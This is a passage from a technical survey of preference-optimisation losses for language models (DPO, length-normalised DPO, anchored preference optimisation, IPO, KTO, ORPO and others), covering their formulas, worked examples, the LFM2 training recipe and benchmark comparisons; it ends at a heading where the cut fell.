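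$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\omega\, f(\Delta - m) + \lambda\, g(\delta)\,\big]$$

Both $\Delta$ and $\delta$ come from the averaged rewards $\bar r_\theta$, which are $\beta$ times the average log-ratio per token:

$$\Delta = \bar r_\theta(x,y_w) - \bar r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \delta = \sigma\big(\bar r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\bar r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The relative component $\Delta$ is the reward difference used in LN-DPO. The absolute component $\delta$ is the difference between the sigmoids of the two rewards. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where a response is as probable as it was under the reference model, and flattens on either side. The value of $\delta$ therefore depends on the rewards' values as well as the difference between them. Averaged rewards of +1 and −1 give $\Delta = 2$, as do rewards of −4 and −6, but $\delta$ is about 0.46 for the first pair and 0.016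 for the second.

The developer chooses the functions $f$ and $g$ that transform the two components, the weights $\omega$ and $\lambda$ that set their importance, and the margin $m$. Because of the minus sign in front, training maximises the expression in brackets, so $f$ and $g$ should increase with their inputs. The margin applies after multiplication by $\beta$, so with $\beta = 5$ and $m = 0.1$, the chosen response's average log-ratio must be 0.02 higher than the rejected one's before $\Delta - m$ reaches zero.

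### Settings and a worked example

The table gives four settings of the formula. The last column uses the pair from the previous section, a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one. At $\beta = 5$ their averaged rewards are 0.25 and 0.50, so $\Delta = -0.25$ and $\delta \approx -0.06$.

| Setting | ω | f(x) | m | λ | g(x) | Loss at the start of training | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
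| LN-DPO | 1 | log σ(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| LN-DPO with a margin | 1 | log σ(x) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Length-normalised APO-zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x | 0 | 0.06 |
| Joint example | 1 | log σ(x) | 0.1 | 0.2 | x | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The *LFM2 Technical Report* lists all of these except the second, which isolates the effect of the margin. APO-zero is one form of anchored preference optimisation, and its loss in this version is $-\delta$. The joint example adds the two parts to get $0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.06 \approx 0.90$. Losses in different rows are not comparable, since APO-zero's always lies between −1 and 1 while the logistic loss has no upper limit. But in every row the loss on this pair is above its starting value, because the rejected response has the higher averaged reward.

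In the joint example, the relative term contributes 0.59 to the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the chosen response's reward, and the absolute term contributes 0.05. The relative term's contribution shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises further above the rejected response's. When the chosen reward is 1.5 and the rejected reward is −1.5, the relative term contributes about 0.05 and the absolute term 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the absolute term therefore matters mainly for pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin.

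The LFM2 developers describe the margin as aligned with SimPO, although their formula keeps the reference model that SimPO removes. They say the absolute component can act as a regulariser that anchors response probabilities.

Other recent work changes the same parts of the loss. Prignano and colleagues used the first setting, also with $\beta = 5$, so that length would not affect the reward gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* replaces the constant $m$ with a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. It then subtracts this margin from $\Delta$ and divides the result by a scale for each prompt, which the developer estimates before training and keeps fixed throughout.

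*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds a different kind of absolute term. It trains Qwen3.5-4B with LN-DPO plus a supervised fine-tuning term that uses only the chosen responses. After training, the probability per token was still close to its reference-model value for chosen responses, but had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million for rejected ones. The LFM2 formula can't express this combined loss, because $g$ acts only on a difference between the two responses.

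### The LFM2 recipe

Liquid AI applied these losses after supervised fine-tuning, starting with about one million conversations from open and proprietary datasets. For each conversation, the developers sampled five responses from the fine-tuned model and added those already in the data (one for instruction datasets, two for preference datasets). A jury of language models scored all the responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. In a tie, the developers favoured the model's own response, to keep the training data close to what the model already produces.

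For instruction-following data, they also revised the chosen responses with CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), a method from the same paper as APO. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering for quality, unwanted behaviour and length.

Training lasted two epochs with $\beta = 5$, a batch size of 2,048, a context length of 1,024 tokens and a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$. If each conversation supplies one pair, this is only about 680 updates. The reference model had learned to imitate some of the chosen responses before the preference stage began. The developers had put the chosen halves of existing preference pairs into the fine-tuning data, where they made up 8.2% of the mixture for most of the models.

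The *LFM2 Technical Report* contains no ablation of the objective, which would change one part of the loss and keep the rest of the recipe fixed. Its list of training settings omits $\omega$, $\lambda$ and $m$, and its appendices cover distillation, model merging, evaluation and multilingual vision tests. The benchmark tables compare the finished models with those of other companies. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 79.6%, compared with 71.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. The developers credit their instruction-following results to the CLAIR revisions, but they don't report a run without them. They also don't report the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so it is unclear how much averaging changed the training signal on this dataset.

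The announcement of the family's 8.3-billion-parameter model, Liquid AI's *LFM2-8B-A1B*, adds that the final model is a merge of checkpoints trained with each objective. The developers used task arithmetic, which subtracts a base model's parameters from those of each trained model and adds a weighted sum of the differences back to the base:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

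Merging models differs from training one model on the joint loss. After one small step of plain gradient descent from the same starting point, the two methods would give nearly the same result, because the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients. Over hundreds of steps, however, each run computes its gradients at different weights. The merged model's scores therefore give no direct evidence about the joint example.

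Liquid AI has since moved towards reinforcement learning. *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, its May 2026 announcement of a successor model, describes large-scale reinforcement learning and a narrower preference stage to reduce "doom loops", in which a model repeats itself during long reasoning. This stage finds tokens that tend to start a loop and shifts their probability to plausible alternatives. The announcement does not mention the length-normalised losses.

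### Other functions of the relative gap

The LFM2 formula leaves $f$ open. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, study this choice for losses on summed log-ratios. Their family, GPO, has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\beta\rho)\big], \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

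where $h$ is a convex function that decreases at zero. In LFM2's notation, $h$ corresponds to $-f$. The idea comes from binary classification: predicting which of two responses a person prefers is a yes-or-no problem, and statisticians have studied many losses for such problems.

With $u = \beta\rho$, DPO uses the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, IPO the squared loss $(u-1)^2$, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$. Once $u$ exceeds 1, the logistic loss keeps falling, the hinge loss stays at zero, and the squared loss rises again. If a model can order all its training pairs correctly, the logistic loss therefore pushes the gap towards infinity, while the other two stop increasing it at a finite value.

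Near the start of training the losses are more alike. For small $\rho$,

$$h(\beta\rho) \approx h(0) + h'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The linear term widens the gap and the quadratic term holds it near zero. Their balance depends on $\beta\,|h''(0)/h'(0)|$. The ratio $|h''(0)/h'(0)|$ is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ initially behaves like IPO with $\beta = 0.05$.

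Tang and colleagues point out that the quadratic term differs from the KL penalty of RLHF. It covers only responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over responses sampled from the policy. Unlike the KL divergence, $\rho$ can be zero even when the policy has moved away from the reference model, because both responses may have become less probable by the same factor. GPO has no absolute term to prevent this. It also doesn't average over tokens, and it leaves out the supervised term in the original version of SLiC.

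Tang and colleagues found that different choices of $h$ gave similar results once they had tuned $\beta$ for each, both in a controlled experiment modelled on that of Gao and colleagues and on summarisation. The best $\beta$ varied considerably, so if a comparison uses the same $\beta$ for every loss, a difference in scale can look like a difference in quality.

### IPO, KTO and ORPO

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) lists the formulas of a dozen preference losses. Three of them show the limits of the LFM2 formula. In the table, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the summed implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of their token probabilities.

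| Loss | Formula for one pair | Terms | Reference model | Averages over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | $(r_w - r_l - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | Relative | Yes | No |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\,\sigma(r_w - z) - \lambda_l\,\sigma(z - r_l)$ | Absolute | Yes | No |
| ORPO | $-\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\big)$ | Both | No | Yes |

IPO fits the formula when its rewards are averaged over tokens, with $f(x) = -x^2$, $m = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 0$. GPO's version has a target of 1 instead of 1/2, but doubling its $\beta$ gives the same loss up to a constant factor.

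KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) compares each reward with a moving reference point $z$, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It can also learn from single responses labelled good or bad. If $\lambda_w = \lambda_l = 1$ and $z = 0$, its loss on a pair is $-1 - \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$. Apart from the constant $-1$, this is the APO-zero loss without averaging.

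ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) falls outside the formula because it has no reference model and its first term is a supervised loss on the chosen response alone. Its second term compares odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues show that when the chosen response has the higher average log-likelihood, this second term is at most

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-p_l}\,\big(\log p_w - \log p_l\big)\right)$$

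and is very close to it when the difference is small. ORPO therefore already contained a length-normalised comparison without a reference model, the central idea of SimPO, which appeared later. In place of a constant $\beta$ it has a coefficient that depends on the rejected response: 2 if that response's average token probability is 0.5, and 5 if it is 0.8.

### RainbowPO's seven components

Zhao and colleagues classify ten earlier losses by seven components:

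- length normalisation
- the link function, which is GPO's $h$
- a margin, which they also call home advantage
- the reference policy
- contextual scaling, which multiplies the reward gap by a factor based on the reference model's uncertainty
- rejection sampling, which changes how the developer selects the training pairs
- a supervised loss

SimPO, for example, has length normalisation and a margin but no reference policy. KTO appears in their experiments but not in the classification.

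They then tested the components by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the model and used a reward model to select the best and worst. The table shows how each component changed the average of four AlpacaEval 2 scores, in percentage points. These are the raw and length-controlled win rates under two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

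| Component | Added to DPO | Added to LN-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference policy | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared link function (IPO) | −1.21 | – |
| Supervised loss | – | −2.26 |

Zhao and colleagues call the first four components effective. Their final method, RainbowPO, keeps three and drops rejection sampling, which lowered the scores when combined with averaging. The mixed reference policy is a compromise between the usual reference model and the constant margin that SimPO uses instead.

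The evidence for some of these labels is weak. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the standard errors are about 0.8 points for a length-controlled win rate and 1.5 for a raw one, so gains of 0.04 to 0.16 are indistinguishable from zero. The gain from length normalisation is larger, but the listed settings also raise the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, which may explain part of the gain. All the results are for one starting model and one benchmark.

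These tests bear on only the relative term in LFM2's joint example. The test of LN-DPO with a margin used $\beta = 10$ and a margin of 0.05, which are not far from LFM2's values, and found a small drop in performance that could be noise. None of the seven components is an absolute term measured against the reference model. The closest is the supervised loss, which performed worst of all, but it raises the chosen response's probability without limit and ignores the rejected response. Its result is therefore little evidence about LFM2's absolute term $\delta$, which levels off for both responses.

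### When two losses are equivalent

A classification by components doesn't show whether two losses with different formulas have the same objective. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, addresses this question with an algorithm called Opal. It describes a loss on pairs as a sequence of three operations on the gap between two scores: adding a term for each response, multiplying the gap by a weight, and applying a function to the result. A loss is reducible if it meets three conditions:

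- Each added term is a difference between scores that belong to single responses.
- The weight depends only on the prompt.
- The function is strictly monotone.

Opal converts every reducible loss to a canonical form and treats two losses as equivalent if their forms match. For a loss that can't be reduced, it produces a counterexample, such as two pairs with the same prompt but different weights.

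Gaikwad reduces 25 of 33 methods to 14 different forms. Ten of the 25 methods, including several derived from game theory, share DPO's form. IPO shares another form with IPO-MD, an online variant. KTO cannot be reduced because its weights depend on the pair. SimPO and ORPO share a form, but the scores Gaikwad compares omit SimPO's margin and ORPO's supervised term, so the result does not cover the complete losses.

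LN-DPO is not among the 33. It meets all three conditions, since each averaged reward depends on only one response. But its form must differ from DPO's, because the two can rank the same pair differently, as they do with the 400-token and 100-token responses.

Gaikwad treats losses as equivalent if they rank the same response higher in every pair, even though their gradients and the resulting trained models may differ. LN-DPO and length-normalised APO-zero are equivalent in this sense. Because the sigmoid is increasing, $\delta$ is positive exactly when $\Delta$ is, so the two losses always rank the same response higher. But when both averaged rewards fall by the same amount, only APO-zero's loss can change.

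## The absolute term: anchored preference optimisation

The reward gap on which DPO and LN-DPO depend can widen in three ways: the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, both become more probable but the chosen one by more, or both become less probable but the rejected one by more. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that these outcomes may produce very different models, and they propose APO, a family of losses, to control which one occurs.

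Whether training should make the chosen responses more probable depends on how good they are compared with the model's own. Suppose the chosen responses in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own 9. Making the chosen responses more probable could then make the model worse, even though every label in the dataset is correct. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from models that ranked below Llama 3 8B Instruct in Chatbot Arena.

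### APO-zero and APO-down

The two main losses in the family suit opposite situations. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, summed over tokens as in DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down, and is meant for chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down is meant for chosen responses that are worse than the model's own. Its first term lowers the chosen reward, and its second keeps the rejected reward below the chosen one.

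The gradients contain the slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. With $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, they are

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(r_w)\nabla_w - \sigma'(r_l)\nabla_l\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(r_w)\nabla_w - \sigma'(r_w - r_l)(\nabla_w - \nabla_l)\big]$$

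The table shows both losses on three pairs, each with a reward difference of 2. The pushes are the weights on the chosen and rejected log-probabilities before multiplying by $\beta$. A plus sign means training raises the log-probability, and a minus sign means training lowers it.

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-zero pushes | APO-down loss | APO-down pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
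| 3, 1 | 0.13 | −0.22 | +0.05, −0.20 | 0.07 | +0.06, −0.10 |
| 1, −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | +0.20, −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.09, −0.10 |
| −1, −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | +0.20, −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.09, −0.10 |

DPO's pushes are +0.12 and −0.12 in every row, so like APO-zero, it always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The chosen response can still become less probable, because both responses depend on the same parameters and an update that lowers one can also lower the other. DPO does not adjust for this. APO-zero puts most of its weight on the chosen response when both rewards are negative, and most on the rejected response when both are positive. This pulls the two rewards back towards an even spread around zero, which is the reward when the policy matches the reference model.

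However, APO-zero gives the first and last pairs the same loss because it penalises a shared rise as much as a shared fall. Only APO-down gives them different losses.

APO-down, despite its name, does not always push the chosen response down. At the start of training both rewards are zero and the two terms for the chosen reward cancel, so the loss lowers only the rejected reward. Once the rejected reward has fallen, the loss also starts to lower the chosen reward. But when the chosen reward is negative, the loss lowers it further only if the rejected reward has fallen more than twice as far. If the chosen reward is −3 and the rejected reward is −4, for example, the loss pushes the chosen reward back up.

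### Why the gradients fade

The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at a reward of zero, 0.105 at ±2 and 0.018 at ±4. A response whose probability has already changed a lot therefore has little further influence on APO-zero's updates. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite the KTO developers' suggestion that such scaling makes training more robust.

The slope shrinks as the reward moves away from zero on either side, so APO-zero also does little to correct a response whose reward has moved far in the wrong direction. For a pair with a chosen reward of −6 and a rejected reward of −4, DPO applies a weight of 0.88 to both responses, while APO-zero applies 0.002 to the chosen one and 0.018 to the rejected one.

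Close to zero, the absolute character of the loss disappears. A series expansion of the sigmoid gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} \approx -\frac{r_w - r_l}{4} + \frac{r_w^3 - r_l^3}{48}$$

While both rewards are small, the first term dominates, and it depends only on the reward difference. The anchor starts to matter when the rewards approach 1 or −1.

Response length affects how soon this fading happens. Suppose the average log-ratio is 0.1 per token and $\beta = 0.1$. A 100-token response has a summed reward of 1 and a slope of 0.197, while a 400-token response has a reward of 4 and a slope of 0.018. APO-zero then gives each token in the long response about one eleventh the weight of a token in the short one. DPO can't produce this imbalance, because it applies one sigmoid weight to the whole pair. If the rewards are instead averaged over tokens, with $\beta = 5$, both responses have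 a reward of 0.5 and a slope of 0.235. Dividing by token count therefore makes the fading depend on the average log-ratio per token, regardless of length.

APO-zero on averaged rewards is a special case of the formula in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, but APO-down is not, even with averaged rewards. The second term of APO-down fits the formula with $f(x) = \sigma(x)$. The first term does not fit, because it depends on the chosen reward alone, while the formula's absolute component $\delta$ is always a difference between the two responses. The table's first and last pairs prove that no choice of functions can fix this. Both pairs have $\Delta = 2$ and $\delta \approx 0.22$, so any loss in the LFM2 family is the same for both, but their APO-down losses are 0.07 and −0.61.

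### CLAIR and the four datasets

CLAIR, the revision method that the LFM2 developers also used, limits differences unrelated to quality between the paired responses in the preference data. Two responses to a prompt can differ in many such ways, and a loss on pairs will use any difference that separates them. In CLAIR, the model being trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then revises it to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, copying everything that needs no correction, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In one example, the original answer says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three.

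D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the model to train and GPT-4 Turbo as reviser or judge:

- **CLAIR:** the model's answer against GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it.
- **On-policy judge:** two answers from the model, ranked by the judge.
- **Off-policy judge:** existing UltraFeedback answers from other models, already ranked.
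- **Stronger Preferred:** the model's answer against one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

After filtering, the on-policy set had about 32,000 pairs and the others about 29,000. The two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for the on-policy set, 24% for Stronger Preferred and 18% for the off-policy set. The filter removed revisions that changed the length of the original answer too much. This probably made length differences smaller in CLAIR than in ordinary preference data, which would reduce the effect of averaging over tokens.

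### Results on Llama 3 8B Instruct

For each combination of dataset and loss, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained for 18 epochs and saved the model after each one. They used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, and no length normalisation. They cut prompts and responses to 512 tokens each.

Their main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, which consists of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether each response matches the correct answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 41.45% before training, about 17 points below GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the best and average gains across the 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on the June 2024 version. The last two columns are averages for the two checkpoints with the best MixEval-Hard scores.

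| Dataset | Loss | Best gain | Mean gain | Change in length-controlled win rate | Change in length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 2.65 | +966 |
| | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.08 | +520 |
| | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −6.30 | +2,559 |
| On-policy judge | DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 4.98 | +341 |
| | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.51 | +484 |
| | APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 7.63 | +386 |
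| Off-policy judge | DPO | 1.10 | −0.74 | 2.94 | −158 |
| | APO-zero | 0.80 | −1.99 | −2.42 | −395 |
| | APO-down | 2.70 | 0.64 | 2.40 | −203 |
| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −2.89 | +597 |
| | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | 0.89 | +243 |
| | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | 1.87 | +10,001 |

The results on CLAIR and the off-policy set match the theory. APO-zero did best on CLAIR, where a stronger model had improved the chosen responses, and its gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. APO-down did best on the off-policy set, where most chosen responses came from weaker models. The on-policy results are less clear, since APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down had the higher average and the higher length-controlled win rate.

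Training on Stronger Preferred made the model worse with all three losses, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone improved it by up to 2.45 points. The chosen responses were therefore useful as examples, and the harm came from contrasting them with the model's own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the difference in results between Stronger Preferred and CLAIR to irrelevant contrasts. The likelihoods changed similarly during training on the two datasets, so they were little help in predicting the difference in benchmark scores.

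Length changes also depended on both the loss and the data. On CLAIR, APO-zero added about half as many characters as DPO, but on the on-policy set it added more. APO-down added 10,001 characters on Stronger Preferred, which suggests that the model often failed to stop, yet its length-controlled win rate still rose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt such scores. If a model always writes much more than the baseline, there are no short answers from which to estimate how it would do at the baseline's length.

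APO-zero's advantage over DPO is less secure than the headline gain suggests. Its lead shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9 on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, which has different questions. On that version, the best gains from training on CLAIR were 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their benchmark scores also inflates the maximum. The June version has 988 questions, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for a single score. About half of APO-zero's gain came from trivia questions, while its score on the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

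In an appendix, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split every pair into two separate examples and trained on them with an unpaired version of APO-zero. Splitting the pairs leaves the total loss over the dataset unchanged apart from a constant, because the loss is a sum of one function of $r_w$ and another of $r_l$. But the best gain on CLAIR fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points in June, and from 5.95 to 3.20 in August. Batching may explain some of the drop. When both halves of a CLAIR pair are in the same batch, their gradients on shared text can largely cancel, so the update comes mostly from the revised parts. If so, part of the benefit of APO-zero with CLAIR came from processing the responses together rather than from the anchor.

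### Whether the chosen response becomes more probable

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the rewards of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, and APO-down the lowest for both. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and like APO-down for the rest of training.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) test the effect more directly in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*. They trained CosyVoice, a model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens, with human recordings as the chosen responses and the model's own output as the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, APO-zero made 99.8% of a fixed set of recordings more probable, while DPO did so for none of them. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.083 under APO-zero and fell by 0.348 under DPO.

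APO-zero was also less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO. Before training, a speech recogniser's word error rate on the model's speech was 3.87% in one test set. After DPO it was 4.59% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 29.78% with $\beta = 0.01$, while after APO-zero it stayed below 3.8% at both values. These are single estimates, and they cover only two values of $\beta$, one model and one source of recordings. Vu and colleagues also found settings in which APO-zero made the recordings more probable, as intended, but made the generated speech harder to understand.

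### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether APO-zero and similar losses keep their advantage when every method gets the same tuning. They compared four relative losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that they class as absolute: APO-zero, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). The original ORPO and ASFT combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part of both into a separate stage and gave each loss a tunable $\beta$.

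For the main experiments, they fine-tuned base models on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations and then trained for one epoch on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best setting. They normalised for length only where the original method did. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and plain Arena-Hard win rates for the 8B model. For Qwen2.5-14B, which they trained on mathematical data instead, it gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

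| Loss | Type | Length-normalised | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Relative | No | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 32.78 |
| IPO | Relative | No | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 32.27 |
| SimPO | Relative | Yes | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 31.48 |
| ORPO | Relative | Yes | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 32.77 |
| APO-zero | Absolute | No | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 30.81 |
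| NCA | Absolute | No | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 30.79 |
| Cal-DPO | Absolute | No | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 30.97 |
| ASFT | Absolute | Yes | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 30.78 |

Every relative loss beat every absolute loss on the 8B model and on the 14B mathematics tests. The same was true of Mistral 7B. No method was clearly better than DPO. On the 8B model, ORPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.4 points higher than DPO's, but the standard errors were about 0.8 points each. SimPO led DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

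The differences were smaller elsewhere. With the 3B model, the eight length-controlled win rates were within about 1.1 points of each other. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts, APO-zero had the highest win rate (92.6%, against 91.2% for DPO). On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups overlapped, although APO-zero had the lowest score of the eight.

A lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gap on the 8B model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, the lowest-scoring relative loss reached 25.67% and the highest-scoring absolute loss 22.75%. They also ran a permutation test. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, only 1 gives a difference as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. However, the test treats the losses as interchangeable, and a different eight might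 show a smaller gap.

Length normalisation doesn't explain the gap either, because DPO, IPO, APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all use the summed log-ratio without normalising it. On the 8B model, the two relative losses, DPO and IPO, average 27.5%, and the three absolute losses average 23.2%. APO-zero's fading gradient is also an unlikely cause, because NCA and Cal-DPO continue to correct responses that have moved far in the wrong direction, and they scored almost the same as APO-zero.

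Cal-DPO is close in spirit to LFM2's joint loss, since it adds two absolute terms to DPO's relative one. In this version, with $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the summed log-ratios, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\ell_w - \ell_l) + \left(\ell_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\ell_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The best setting for the 8B model was $\beta = 0.0003$, which puts the two targets at about +1,667 and −1,667. At the start of training, the slope of each squared term has a magnitude of about 3,333, compared with 0.5 for the relative term. The absolute terms dominate the relative one, so we can infer little from Cal-DPO's result about a joint loss with a small absolute weight, such as LFM2's 0.2.

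### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how each kind of loss treats the average score of the responses to a prompt, which they call prompt-specific bias. A relative loss ignores a shared shift in both scores, so it gives the model no reason to alter this average. An absolute loss usually does change. For APO-zero, its derivative with respect to such a shift is

$$\sigma'(r_l) - \sigma'(r_w)$$

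which is zero only if the two rewards have the same size. The model therefore gets a signal to shift the average even on pairs that it already orders correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity that the model could otherwise spend on harder pairs.

One test of the idea used small neural networks that scored pairs of numbers. In one condition, a bias of 0.9 was added to both scores for about half of the prompts, which left the correct order unchanged. Without the bias, relative and absolute losses were equally accurate at every network size. With the bias, relative losses were more accurate when the hidden layer had three units, but there was no clear difference with one unit, and the gap disappeared above four. The absolute losses removed more of the bias, as the explanation predicts.

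This pattern resembles the results on language models, where the gap was small for the 3B model and for easy summarisation but large for the 8B model on general instructions. The trained 8B models also fit this account, because their scores varied more from prompt to prompt after relative losses than after absolute ones. The evidence from the 3B models was mixed. The account would be more convincing if it could predict, before training, which tasks are of intermediate difficulty for a given model. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the bias is ever useful, and limit their conclusions to fixed datasets of preference pairs.

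### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies agree where their data are most alike. Both trained on ranked answers from UltraFeedback, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call the off-policy judge set. In their experiments on this set, APO-zero did worse than DPO by 0.3 points in best gain on the June version of MixEval-Hard and by 5.4 points in length-controlled win rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that APO-zero trailed DPO by 3.7 points in length-controlled win rate on the 8B model. APO-zero's large advantage came from CLAIR data, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did not use. They also left out APO-down, which did better than DPO on the off-policy set in MixEval-Hard, though not in length-controlled win rate.

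The two groups disagree about when APO-zero should work. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was already better than most of the models behind the chosen responses, so their rule predicts a poor result for APO-zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from a fine-tuned base model with a length-controlled win rate of only 10.3%. The chosen responses were probably better than that model's own, which should favour APO-zero, but all four relative losses beat it.

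Tuning may account for part of the difference. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat and summarisation experiments, the best $\beta$ was between 0.001 and 0.01 for APO-zero and between 0.003 and 0.05 for DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used 0.1 for both and trained for 18 epochs instead of one. They may have compared two poorly tuned losses, one of which was less sensitive to the setting. The speech results also suggest that APO-zero can be less sensitive to a poor $\beta$ than DPO, although there the poor value was the lower one. Lower sensitivity helps a developer who can do only a few runs, but it doesn't make the loss better after careful tuning.

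### Released models and averaged rewards

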